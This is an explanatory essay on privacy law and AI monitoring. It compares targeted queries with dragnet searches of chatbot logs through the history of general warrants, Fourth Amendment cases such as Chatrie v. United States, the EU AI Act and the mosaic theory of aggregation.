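# Targeted Queries and Dragnet Surveillance in AI Monitoring

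## What AI monitoring is and why the law forbids general searches

AI monitoring is the use of software, increasingly language models, to watch what people do with AI systems and what AI systems do on their own. It covers conversations with chatbots, the logs of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step), and older records, such as email, that a model can now read at very low cost. Companies monitor to catch fraud, abuse and malfunction. The same tools can also be used to investigate far broader questions about what people think or intend, and much of the dispute over AI monitoring is about where the boundary between these uses lies.

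Suppose a reviewer at a company with a popular chatbot opens one account because an automated monitor flagged a message asking how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The reviewer reads the conversation, records the reason for looking and closes the file. The next day, the same reviewer asks a language model to find every user whose chats suggest a plan to leak documents to a journalist. No one has complained about any of these users. The model searches everyone's conversations and produces a list of names.

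The search for leakers is a dragnet, a search of many people with no prior reason to suspect most of them. English and American judges have dealt with such searches by officials for more than 250 years, and their objections are specific enough that we can check whether they apply to an AI system.

### From collection to action

Monitoring has six stages. The first is collection, because a user's message has to reach the provider (the company that runs the model) before the model can answer it. The second is retention, the choice to keep a copy, whether for a month or for years. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing them. The third is automated processing. A classifier, a model that assigns content to categories such as harmful or harmless, may run over every message and flag anything that may need attention.

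The fourth stage is the query, a request for records that match a selector, which can be a name, phrase or description. Investigators have long used account numbers and keywords as selectors. A language model can also use a description such as "seems to be planning a leak", which no list of keywords captures well. A person may then read some of the results, and finally someone may act on them by warning the user, closing the account or calling the police. A case can skip stages (a classifier may block a message that no human reads), and a query can come years after the data was collected, for a purpose nobody had in mind at the time.

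The monitor may be the AI provider, an employer that pays for its staff's accounts, or the state, which often gets its data by demanding it from a company. They mostly monitor users, but they also monitor AI agents to catch errors and sabotage. An agent's log tends to be full of other people's mail, files and names.

### General warrants

The legal objection to dragnets took shape in London in the 1760s. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, issued a warrant for the people behind issue No. 45 of *The North Briton*, which had attacked a speech by the King, but the warrant named none of them. His messengers entered the house of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament and the paper's principal author, and took his papers. Wilkes sued. In *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), Chief Justice Charles Pratt of the Court of Common Pleas objected in his summing-up to the jury that the warrant specified no offender and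 that the messengers made no inventory of what they took. They therefore had discretion to search wherever their suspicions might fall. The jury awarded Wilkes £1,000. vLex's *Wilkes Cases 19 Howell's State Trials (1763–1768)* reports that in an earlier suit over the same warrant, Pratt had also complained that it rested on no sworn accusation.

This was plainly a general warrant, an authorisation to search that names no particular person, place or thing. The Court of Common Pleas' *Entick v. Carrington* (1765) was a harder case because Halifax's warrant did name its target, the writer John Entick. It told four messengers to bring him in with his books and papers, but did not say which ones. They spent four hours in his house opening drawers and reading. Pratt, by then Lord Camden, held the seizure unlawful. Because the warrant did not distinguish one paper from another, a messenger could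 hardly exceed his orders: "he cannot take more than all." Camden contrasted this with a search for stolen goods, where the owner had to swear that the goods were in a given place, come along to identify them, and answer for trespass if they were not there. He also rejected the idea of making the warrants lawful by requiring an inventory and a witness, because judges who added restrictions to repair an unlawful power would be legislating.

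The editor who printed Camden's judgment in full worked from a friend's copy, believing that Camden had burned the original. A manuscript report at Lincoln's Inn casts doubt on whether Camden spoke two of its most famous passages. One is the declaration that people entered society to secure their property, but the judgment's reasoning about seizing every paper does not depend on it.

In the American colonies, customs officers held writs of assistance. Justia's *Search and Seizure* explains that these writs let the bearer enter any house to look for smuggled goods and commanded all subjects to help. A writ expired six months after the sovereign's death, so when George II died in October 1760, the officers in Massachusetts had to apply for new ones. Boston merchants opposed them, and James Otis argued the merchants' case in February 1761. In John Adams's "Abstract of the Argument", Otis objected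 that the writ was universal, perpetual and transferable from one officer to the next, and that its holder did not have to account to any court for how he had used it. As an example, Otis described a customs officer named Ware, whom a magistrate had called in for breaking the Sabbath or for profane swearing. Ware heard the magistrate out, said he would show him "a little of my power", and searched his house from garret to cellar.

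Otis lost. The court asked about English practice, learned that officials there granted general writs freely, and after a second hearing ruled unanimously for the customs men. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2* suggests that the English writs probably caused less abuse because senior officers ordinarily asked for probable cause before allowing a search, and an officer who found nothing was liable in damages. The same legal power could be tolerable or not, depending on how officials customarily used it and what penalties they faced.

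Opposition grew after Parliament extended writs of assistance in 1767. According to *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*, eight states put some guarantee against general warrants into their constitutions between 1776 and 1784. James Madison proposed a federal guarantee in 1789. Britain gave up only the general warrants that secretaries of state had issued. In *Money v. Leach* (1765), Lord Mansfield of the Court of King's Bench had distinguished writs of assistance from those warrants because an act of Parliament authorised the writs.

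The American guarantee became the Fourth Amendment (text in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Its first clause protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Its second requires a warrant to rest on probable cause, supported by oath, and to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized, a requirement lawyers call particularity. The older abuse was the general warrant, which let the government "search first and develop suspicions later", according to a brief quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026).

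### What counts as a search, and by whom

The Amendment does not define a search, and for a long time American courts looked for a physical intrusion on property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded Charles Katz's calls from a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the recording device never penetrated the booth's wall. Justice John Harlan's concurrence, which the National Constitution Center excerpts, supplied the test that courts still use. For there to be a search, the person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

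Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location records, complained that nobody knows whether the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test depends on what people do expect or what they should expect. This ambiguity is serious for AI monitoring because, if the test depends on what people do expect, a provider can reduce its users' privacy by announcing that it scans everything.

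Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a depositor's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Applied in full, the doctrine would remove constitutional protection from every chatbot conversation, since each one goes to a company. But in *Chatrie*, the Court declined to apply it to location records on Google's servers, comparing them to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own wherever they are stored. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the decision as casting serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally. Pennsylvania's highest court had recently taken a different view in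 *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, which Fallon cites for its holding that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

So the constitutional status of chatbot histories is unsettled, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* says it may depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine. The Stored Communications Act may settle the practical question sooner. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the Act already requires a warrant for users' prompts and a model's responses. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in autumn 2025, sought one user's ChatGPT history, according to Best Lawyers. The law professor Paul Ohm, whose argument Stanford CIS summarises, expects that investigators will also seek reverse searches of chatbot records, which start from a place, time or phrase and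 look for the people who match it.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which concerned a parcel held by a private freight carrier, the U.S. Supreme Court called the Amendment "wholly inapplicable" to a search by a private individual who is not acting as the government's agent or with an official's participation or knowledge.

Other rules apply when a private searcher turns to the police. Officers may repeat the private search to confirm what the searcher reported, but the NCJRS Virtual Library's *US v Jacobsen* (1984) notes that courts must separately judge whether anything further is reasonable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walter v. United States* (1980), the FBI still needed a warrant to examine what was inside some packages that a private party had already opened. According to the Alameda County District Attorney's *Searches by Civilians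 and Police Agents*, a private searcher can become a police agent if an officer requests, induces, instigates or authorises the search.

If the reviewer read the pathogen message on the company's own initiative and reported it, the Amendment would generally let police read the same conversation, but not automatically the rest of the account. If a detective had asked the company to look, the Amendment could have applied from the start. Before the *Chatrie* ruling, AEI's *Chatrie v. United States and You* warned that if courts didn't maintain this boundary, investigators could assign "queries" to a private company, decline to call them searches, and use the results freely.

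### Why hold a company to this standard

A provider that scans its own service therefore breaks no rule of American constitutional law, and the Wilkes and Entick cases do not apply to it as constitutional law. But *Entick* was a suit for trespass, a wrong that any private person can commit. Halifax's messengers lost because they could point to no law that gave them more right to search a man's desk than a stranger had. Pratt and Otis objected to searches with no named target, no record and nobody to answer to. An employee with unrestricted query access to millions of conversations has the same discretion, whether the employer is a government or a company.

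A company can build an index of its users' intentions for its own reasons, and the state can then request it. The breadth of private monitoring therefore partly determines how much information the state can obtain.

The analogy is weak in some places, most obviously because Entick never agreed to anything, while a chatbot user has accepted terms of service. *Federal Court Rules AI Chatbot Communications Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* reports that in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff found that the terms for Anthropic's Claude, which permit data collection and possible disclosure, left no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. But that ruling concerned legal privilege, not searches, and agreeing that a company may collect data does not amount to agreeing to any query its staff might later run on it.

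Another difference is that a user who dislikes one provider can switch to a rival or run an open model at home, though an employee on a company account usually can't. A provider also can't imprison anyone. The worst it can do directly is close an account, though it can also report the user to the police. Finally, the provider takes part in the conversations it scans, because its model writes half of each one. This gives it a reason to look that the messengers who searched Entick's papers didn't have.

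These differences affect how strong a reason a company should need before it searches. They are much weaker grounds for excusing it from saying in advance what it is looking for, or from keeping a record. The particularity rule is therefore a better guide for private monitoring than the *Katz* test, which a company can weaken by rewriting its terms.

### Scanned, returned, opened

Three counts help compare searches: the number of people whose data the search processes (*scanned*), the number whose data it returns (*returned*), and the number whose data a human reads (*opened*). The messengers in Entick's house could process a paper only by reading it, so the distinction would have mattered little there.

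Suppose the chatbot company has ten million users. The search for leakers scans all ten million accounts, returns perhaps 4,000 and leads the reviewer to open 60. A warrant for one named user's history can limit all three numbers to one. In the pathogen case, the reviewer also opened only one account, and for a stated reason, but the classifier that flagged it had scanned all ten million users' messages.

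## Particularity: what makes a search targeted

Particularity is the requirement that a search state in advance whom or what it covers. To meet it, a search needs a named object, which can be a person, an account, or the records of one place at one time. It also needs a reason to look at that object and not at others, and limits of time and scope that fit the reason. It should leave few choices to whoever carries it out. A search can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The warrant against John Entick named him but still failed, because it covered every paper in his house.

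American courts usually put the rule more loosely. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the phone-location case decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older formula that a search must be "carefully tailored to its justifications" and must not turn into a wide-ranging exploratory one. The majority wrote that judges typically look at how much area and time a search covers, and that they must also take the technology into account.

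### Probable cause and size

People often confuse particularity with probable cause, a separate requirement that concerns the strength of the evidence. For probable cause, a magistrate has to find a "fair probability" that the place holds the material police want, and that the material would help to catch or convict someone. Particularity requires the search to stay within what that evidence supports.

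Suppose police have a reliable tip that a dealer keeps drugs in one flat of a 200-flat building, but they don't know which flat. A warrant for all 200 flats would be far too broad, despite the strong evidence that there are drugs in the building. A warrant can also be specific but lack evidence. For example, a warrant for the blue suitcase in flat 4B would be unjustified if the officer picked the flat at random.

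The two requirements overlap when a search covers several people. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, and they searched the customers too. The Supreme Court held that being in the tavern did not give police a reason to search each customer. Much of the argument over database searches is about whether the people in a database are like those customers.

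Particularity also depends on more than the number of people searched. An employee who opens a former girlfriend's chat history searches only one person, but has no legitimate reason to. An auditor who pulls the expense records of 300 named staff because each approved payments to the same fake supplier has a reason to search every one of them. The numbers scanned, returned and opened are good evidence of whether a search was a dragnet, but they aren't conclusive on their own.

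### The Chatrie warrant, step by step

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but they could find out nothing more. On 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant, which demands data about the phones inside a boundary on a map during a set period. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. More than 500 million people worldwide had switched it on.

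The warrant followed a three-step protocol that Google had worked out with law enforcement. In the first step, Google would hand over location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. That circle covers about seven hectares and included the church. Google found 19 users who met these criteria.

At step two, police would "attempt to narrow down the list", and Google would supply more data on the remaining users, still without names. This data covered 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. and showed each phone's location inside and outside the circle. Police chose nine users. At step three, they would narrow the list again, and Google would identify the remaining users. Police chose three, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards.

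| Step | What Google supplied | Scanned | Returned | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Positions inside the circle over one hour, no names | Over 500 million | 19 | 19 |
| Two | Positions anywhere over two hours, no names | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The "returned" figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. The "opened" figures assume that officers read everything they received, which they more or less had to do to shorten the list. The "scanned" figures for steps two and three assume that Google could look up the chosen accounts directly.

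Step one scanned an enormous number of people but left the police almost no choices. The warrant fixed the coordinates and the hour in advance, and anyone who applied them to the same data would have got the same 19 users. The police chose that circle and hour because the robber had been there, apparently with a phone. Steps two and three covered far fewer people, but the police chose which ones. The warrant's only guidance for those choices was that officers would compare the location data with what they knew about the time and place of the crime.

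Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, would have held steps two and three unlawful for this reason. She noted that the warrant described an attempt to narrow the list but did not require officers to succeed and set no criteria. The police first asked for the further data and account details of all 19 users, and they cut the list only because Google insisted. In her view, even the shorter list may have been too broad. For three of the nine users, the data showed movements to and from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

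So only a company limited the officers' discretion, and it had no constitutional duty to do so. The police could have met Jackson's objection by going back to the magistrate before each step with a list of devices and a reason for including each one. That would have taken some time, but they had already waited more than three weeks to apply for the warrant.

### What the Court sent back

The majority, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, held that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data, even though it covered only two hours. The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It returned the case to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, to decide whether each step of the warrant was particular and supported by probable cause.

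Chatrie may lose even if the warrant was bad. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie's chances of overcoming the exception were "virtually zero", and the UNC School of Government also expects it to apply.

Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported on 20 October that the court had scheduled argument. The UNC School of Government observes that, until the court rules, we don't know whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant.

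The answer now matters less for Google. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. But many other apps still collect locations (the UNC School of Government cites Starbucks), and the legal question is the same for any large store of records that someone can search by description. The majority acknowledged that it is uncertain how often geofence warrants solve crimes.

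### Does searching a database search everyone in it?

Chatrie's most ambitious argument was that step one was a general warrant, no matter how small the circle was. If that is right, the legality of every reverse search is in doubt.

The argument starts from the fact that Google had to check the records of everyone with Location History switched on to find the phones near the credit union. It then treats that check as the government's act, which seems right to me on an ordinary understanding of agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the judgment, similarly reasoned that officials search when they enlist a private party to do it for them, and that the government did so when it compelled Google to "rummage through" Chatrie's data at step one.

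The next premise, that checking a person's record and finding nothing still counts as searching that person, is harder to establish. Gorsuch took his definition of a search from an 1828 dictionary: to look over or through something for the purpose of finding something. A scan that finds nothing would fit that definition. Alito's account of the same event suggests the opposite, since in his view the police never had access to the Location History files, only to a spreadsheet of facts that Google compiled from them. The majority's holding concerns police acquiring data, so it covers the 19 users whose records Google handed over but does not settle whether the other 500 million were searched. Whether automated reading is a search at all is a separate dispute.

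Finally, the argument assumes that police need a separate reason for each person they search, as they did for the customers in *Ybarra*. If they do, and if the scan searched everyone, step one fails because police had no reason to suspect each of the 500 million people of robbing a credit union. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* recounts Chatrie's comparisons to a warrant to open every safe-deposit box in a bank because one held contraband, and to a warrant to search every apartment in a complex because a dealer kept drugs in one.

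The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had already accepted this reasoning in *United States v. Smith* (2024), which arose from the robbery of a postal driver in Mississippi. The court objected that a geofence warrant never names a user, only a place and time where one might be, and that Google had to search 592 million accounts to comply with this one. It concluded that such warrants are "modern-day general warrants" and that narrowing the boundary cannot make them constitutional. The defendants' convictions stood because the police had acted in good faith. The Congressional Research Service's *Geofence Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* contrasts this opinion with the Fourth Circuit panel's 2024 ruling in *Chatrie* that no search had occurred, which the full court later vacated. According to Just Security, the Supreme Court's decision leaves the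 Fifth Circuit's view intact.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, the law professor Kerr (2026) supports the government in *Chatrie* and rejects the categorical view that geofence warrants are inherently general. He argues that a geofence warrant is particular if it is narrow enough in time and physical space, which treats the object of the search as a place and an hour. Kerr concludes that step one of the warrant was constitutional but is unsure whether step two was. Jackson, who disagrees with him about much else, also has doubts about step two. The digital-rights group CDT (2026) argues that the three-step method did not cure the warrant's lack of particularity, and that the police lacked particularised probable cause.

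The safe-deposit comparison is weaker than it looks, because an officer who opens 500 boxes sees what is in all of them. Google's query gave the police no information about users outside the circle except that their phones had not shown up inside it.

But the Fifth Circuit's worry remains even though the scan is blind. A request for one named person's records may require a computer to run through millions of account names, but all it reveals about everyone else is that they have a different name. A geofence query tests every user on something they did. If it is aimed at a clinic or a protest, it produces a list of patients or protesters by the same method, with the same number of people scanned. The number scanned is therefore a poor test by itself. A better test is what the query would reveal about an innocent person who matched, and whether the reason for the search is good enough to justify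 revealing it. By that standard, step one in *Chatrie* is defensible, since it revealed that a handful of unnamed people had been near a credit union one afternoon. Step two, which followed some of them to a school and a hospital, is much harder to defend.

### Tower dumps and keyword warrants

A tower dump is a record of every phone that connected to a particular mobile-phone mast during a given period. A keyword warrant requires a search engine company to identify who looked up a given phrase. Just Security warns that Chatrie's general-warrant argument would seemingly invalidate both.

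Courts have split over tower dumps. In *Commonwealth v. Perry* (2022), the highest court in Massachusetts considered dumps that had collected data on more than 50,000 people during an investigation of several robberies and a killing. It held that a warrant can authorise a tower dump, but upheld only one of the two warrants. It also required that judges issue any future warrants for tower dumps, and that those warrants include a protocol for disposing of data about uninvolved people. A federal magistrate judge in Mississippi, bound by *Smith*, refused four applications for tower dumps in February 2025. Two months later, in *United States v. Spurlock*, a federal judge in Nevada held that a dump covering 1,686 users had rested on a general warrant, but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

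The leading keyword case is *People v. Seymour* (2023), from Colorado. After an arson attack in Denver killed five members of one family, police asked Google who had searched for the address of the house in the 15 days before the fire. Google returned 61 searches from eight accounts. The Colorado Supreme Court found the warrant particular enough and assumed, without deciding, that it lacked probable cause for each individual. It admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The court thus treated particularity and probable cause as separate requirements, which the general-warrant argument tends to merge. It also found that copying a user's search history interfered with his possessory interest in it, and Gorsuch cited the case for this point in *Chatrie*.

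Pennsylvania's *Kurtz* ruling found no general expectation of privacy in search records. This makes particularity largely irrelevant, because police don't need a warrant to obtain the records. Alito thinks the third-party doctrine clearly covers search histories, though he fears that courts will eventually extend the majority's reasoning to them.

In these cases, how targeted a search is depends greatly on the phrase. Few people have reason to look up a stranger's home address in the two weeks before an arson there. Just Security gives the example of a search for queries about a fast-acting poison after a murder by poison. That search would also return queries from crime novelists, worried parents and chemistry students, and the phrase would not help the police distinguish them from the murderer.

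### The European Union's distinction

The EU's AI Act uses both "targeted" and "untargeted" in Article 5, its list of prohibited practices, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. It makes exceptions for the "targeted search" for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, for imminent threats to life, for terrorist threats, and for finding suspects in listed serious crimes.

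Live facial recognition processes the face of everyone who walks past the camera. A search for one abducted child in a railway station might scan 50,000 people, and the Act can still treat it as targeted because the police know whom they are looking for. Scraping is untargeted because the company collects faces without looking for anyone in particular. Under the Act, then, whether a search is targeted depends on whether it looks for particular people, not on how many people it scans. The Fifth Circuit takes roughly the opposite approach.

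The EU AI Act requires more than a selector, however. Under Article 5(2), police may use a biometric identification system only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual, and only within limits on time, geography and persons. Article 5(3) requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case, police may begin without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. These conditions correspond closely to the four parts of particularity. They do not apply to chat logs, because Article 5(1)(h) covers only biometric identification. They are still a fair model of what a legislature might require for a search that has to scan everyone to find one person.

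### Warrants for chat logs

A warrant for one known user's chats is the easy case for an AI company, at least when it comes to specifying what to search. If police have evidence that a suspect used a chatbot to plan a fraud in March, they can ask for conversations about the fraud in the suspect's account from around that month.

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine, was less straightforward. *Forbes* reported in October 2025 that an undercover agent had been talking online with the suspected administrator of child-abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. One was about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The government then asked OpenAI for the identity and other conversations of the person who had entered those prompts. This was formally a reverse search, because the government started from a text and asked who had written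 it. But the agents already had a suspect and knew that he had typed those words, so the prompts served much as an account number would have.

A demand for everyone who typed a given prompt is different, even if the company runs the same query to answer it. Suppose police investigating a poisoning ask for every user who asked how long a certain toxin takes to work. They have no reason to think the poisoner used a chatbot, and most of the users the query identifies will have asked out of curiosity. The demand is easier to defend if the prompt contains something only the culprit was likely to know and the search covers only dates close to the crime. A magistrate could also require the company to report the number of matches before it released any names, and refuse to authorize their release if there were thousands.

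Language model searches can be less consistent than geofences, which return the same list of phones whenever the same coordinates are applied to the same location data. Two models told to find users who "seem to be planning a poisoning" may return quite different people, and so may one model after a small change to its instructions. Who is exposed then depends partly on the model and partly on whoever wrote the description. Jackson objected to this discretion at steps two and three, but here it enters at the first step, while the search still covers everyone.

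A warrant that names a specific user can still be too broad. A demand for "all conversations" from an account used daily for three years could include discussions of the user's medical worries and marriage, and draft letters to a lawyer, along with the few exchanges about the fraud under investigation.

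## Aggregation and the mosaic theory: how harmless facts become revealing

A long chat history can expose a user's illness or failing marriage even if no single message mentions either. The law professor Daniel Solove calls this effect aggregation. In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), he gives the example of someone who buys a wig and a book about cancer. The book could be for a friend and the wig for a party, but together the purchases suggest that the buyer is having chemotherapy.

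Aggregation harm is the loss of privacy caused by combining facts that reveal little individually. In "A Taxonomy of Privacy" (2006), Solove describes two ways it hurts people. The combination can reveal something they never expected anyone to learn when they disclosed the separate facts. It can also mislead, because it leaves out the context of each fact. For example, an insurer who infers illness from the wig harms the buyer even if it was for a party.

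Anyone, including a shop or an employer, can cause aggregation harm, often without breaking any law. The mosaic theory is the narrower legal idea that many acts of observation, each permissible alone, can together be a search under the Fourth Amendment. *A Shattered Looking Glass* describes it as a reasonable expectation of privacy in certain quantities of information, even where there is none in the individual pieces.

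American judges recognised the harm of aggregating public facts before they had the mosaic theory. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold people's criminal records from reporters, although every conviction was already public somewhere. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records scattered among courthouses and a computerised summary in one place. The case was about freedom of information and involved no search, but Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, describes how an appeals court later used its reasoning to decide what counts as a search.

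### From 28 days to two hours

| Case | Source of the data | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Maynard* (2010), reviewed as *United States v. Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | A reading every seven seconds while the car moved; over 2,000 pages |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Phone-mast records | 7 days ordered from one carrier; 127 days supplied by another | 101 readings a day on average |
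| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) | Cameras on aircraft | About 12 hours a day for six months; images kept for 45 days | One image a second, covering about 32 square miles |
| *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | A reading about every two minutes, so roughly 60 per phone |

Police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring. They got a warrant to put a tracker on his car but installed it a day late and in the wrong jurisdiction, so prosecutors had to argue that the police hadn't needed one. They had a good precedent in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court let police follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone on the road could have seen where it went.

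Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but put the chance of one seeing a whole month of them at "essentially nil". He also thought a month of journeys reveals things no single journey can, such as what a person does repeatedly and what he never does. The court therefore held that the 28 days of tracking, taken together, were a search.

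The Supreme Court agreed that police had searched Jones, but its reason was that attaching the tracker was a trespass. Five justices wrote or joined concurrences that treated long-term tracking as a search even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, compared the tracking with what society expects police to do when they investigate the kind of crime Jones was suspected of. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect that the government can work out their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will".

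A majority took up the idea in *Carpenter*, where police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone records. Each record placed him only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that seven days of records were enough to intrude on it. It did not decide whether a shorter period would be enough. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, notes that some lower courts then accepted the mosaic theory and others rejected it.

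*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* applied the reasoning to an entire city. Baltimore had hired a company to photograph about 90 per cent of the city from the air, which recorded almost everyone there before police had a reason to look at any of them. Police could then use the images to trace people to and from the scenes of serious crimes. Each person appeared as roughly a single pixel, and the aircraft did not fly at night, so nobody could follow a dot from one day to the next. The Fourth Circuit still held that police conducted a search when they accessed the images. It reasoned that people's routines are so distinctive that an analyst could often identify a person from where their dot started and ended the day.

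### The argument in steps

The judges in these cases worded it differently, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Police conduct a search when they learn something that a person reasonably expects to keep private.
2. A long series of ordinary acts can reveal private facts, such as an illness or an affair, that no single act reveals.
3. People reasonably expect that nobody will gather the whole series, because doing so has always been difficult and expensive.
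4. A person can therefore have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the series without having one in any single act.
5. So police who gather the series conduct a search, even if each observation would have been lawful alone.

Judge David Sentelle, who dissented when the appeals court declined to rehear *Jones*, rejected step 4. A driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, he wrote, and "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero" (quoted in Lawfare). His argument assumes that a set of facts reveals only the sum of what each fact reveals, which the book and the wig show is false. It is stronger as a point about legal method, since courts had always judged police conduct one step at a time and had no guidance from earlier cases on how to judge the steps together.

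Kerr, who named the mosaic theory, explains that when an officer sees suspects preparing for a robbery, stops them and pats them down, a court examines the watching, the stop and the pat-down separately. He adds that officers have long combined observations that were not searches to build probable cause, and that courts regarded this as good police work.

Much of Kerr's article is about where the line would fall. Alito wrote that police had "surely" crossed it before the end of four weeks, but gave no reason for that figure. Kerr asks whether a tracker that switches on for one hour a day has produced 28 days of monitoring after 28 days, or only 28 hours. Suppose the limit is seven days, and police track someone for five days, give up, and track him for three more several years later. A court would have to decide whether the first five days still count. A week of tracking also reveals far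 more about a suspect who drives all day than about one who rarely uses his car.

Courts would also need to decide which acts of surveillance to group together. Besides using the tracker, police had watched Jones in person, put a camera outside his club and collected four months of phone-mast records. Kerr asks whether all of these belong in one mosaic, and whether card statements or lists of email contacts should be included. It is also unclear which stage of surveillance creates the mosaic. If a company collects the data for its own purposes and the police only analyse it, or the other way round, the government may have carried out only half of the supposed search.

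Under the mosaic theory, lawful steps can become unlawful afterwards. If an officer starts tracking a car on Monday and the tracking becomes a search on the eighth day, Monday's readings are part of that search. Kerr asks whether a judge should then exclude all the evidence or only what police gathered after the tracking became a search. Officers who plan a month of tracking can avoid the problem by getting a warrant first, but those who extend a short operation, or don't know what another agency has collected, may not anticipate it.

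In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues (2014) used machine learning research to examine whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Kerr criticised their paper too. A threshold found this way would also be temporary, because a better model can infer the same thing from less data.

Kerr accepts that the worry behind the theory is legitimate. He mostly questions whether judges can administer it, and his arguments on that point are strong. They are much weaker against a legislature or a company, which can set a numerical limit in advance. For example, a provider could require a second approval before anyone reads more than 30 days of one user's chats, without having to prove that anything changes on day 31.

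### How Chatrie avoided choosing a number

The government argued in *Chatrie* that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer.

The majority also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once police have learned a lot. In *Katz*, the phone-booth case, the FBI's eavesdropping counted as a search even though the recordings came to just 18 minutes. A grace period would also have raised questions much like those Kerr asked in 2012. If police could take six hours of data without it counting as a search, could they ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would federal and state investigators each get their own six hours? The Court avoided these questions by treating any police access to phone location records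 as a search. Kerr had recommended this kind of solution, in which judges always treat a particular step as a search, as they did with eavesdropping in *Katz*.

In dissent, Alito, who had written the four-justice concurrence in *Jones*, pointed out that the majority still had to draw a line between types of record. Bank statements can show which church people give to and whether they see a psychiatrist, yet police need no warrant for them. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two is a search when tailing him in person for as long is not. The majority's best answer is that an officer has to choose whom to tail beforehand, whereas Google had recorded everybody, so the police could choose the person and the hours later. This is still an argument from aggregation, but it concerns the size of the database, not how much data police take from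 it.

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. This seems right for phone location records, since a defendant no longer has to show that the police collected enough to form a mosaic. The theory probably matters less for chat histories too, if courts treat them like the emails and documents to which the majority compared location records.

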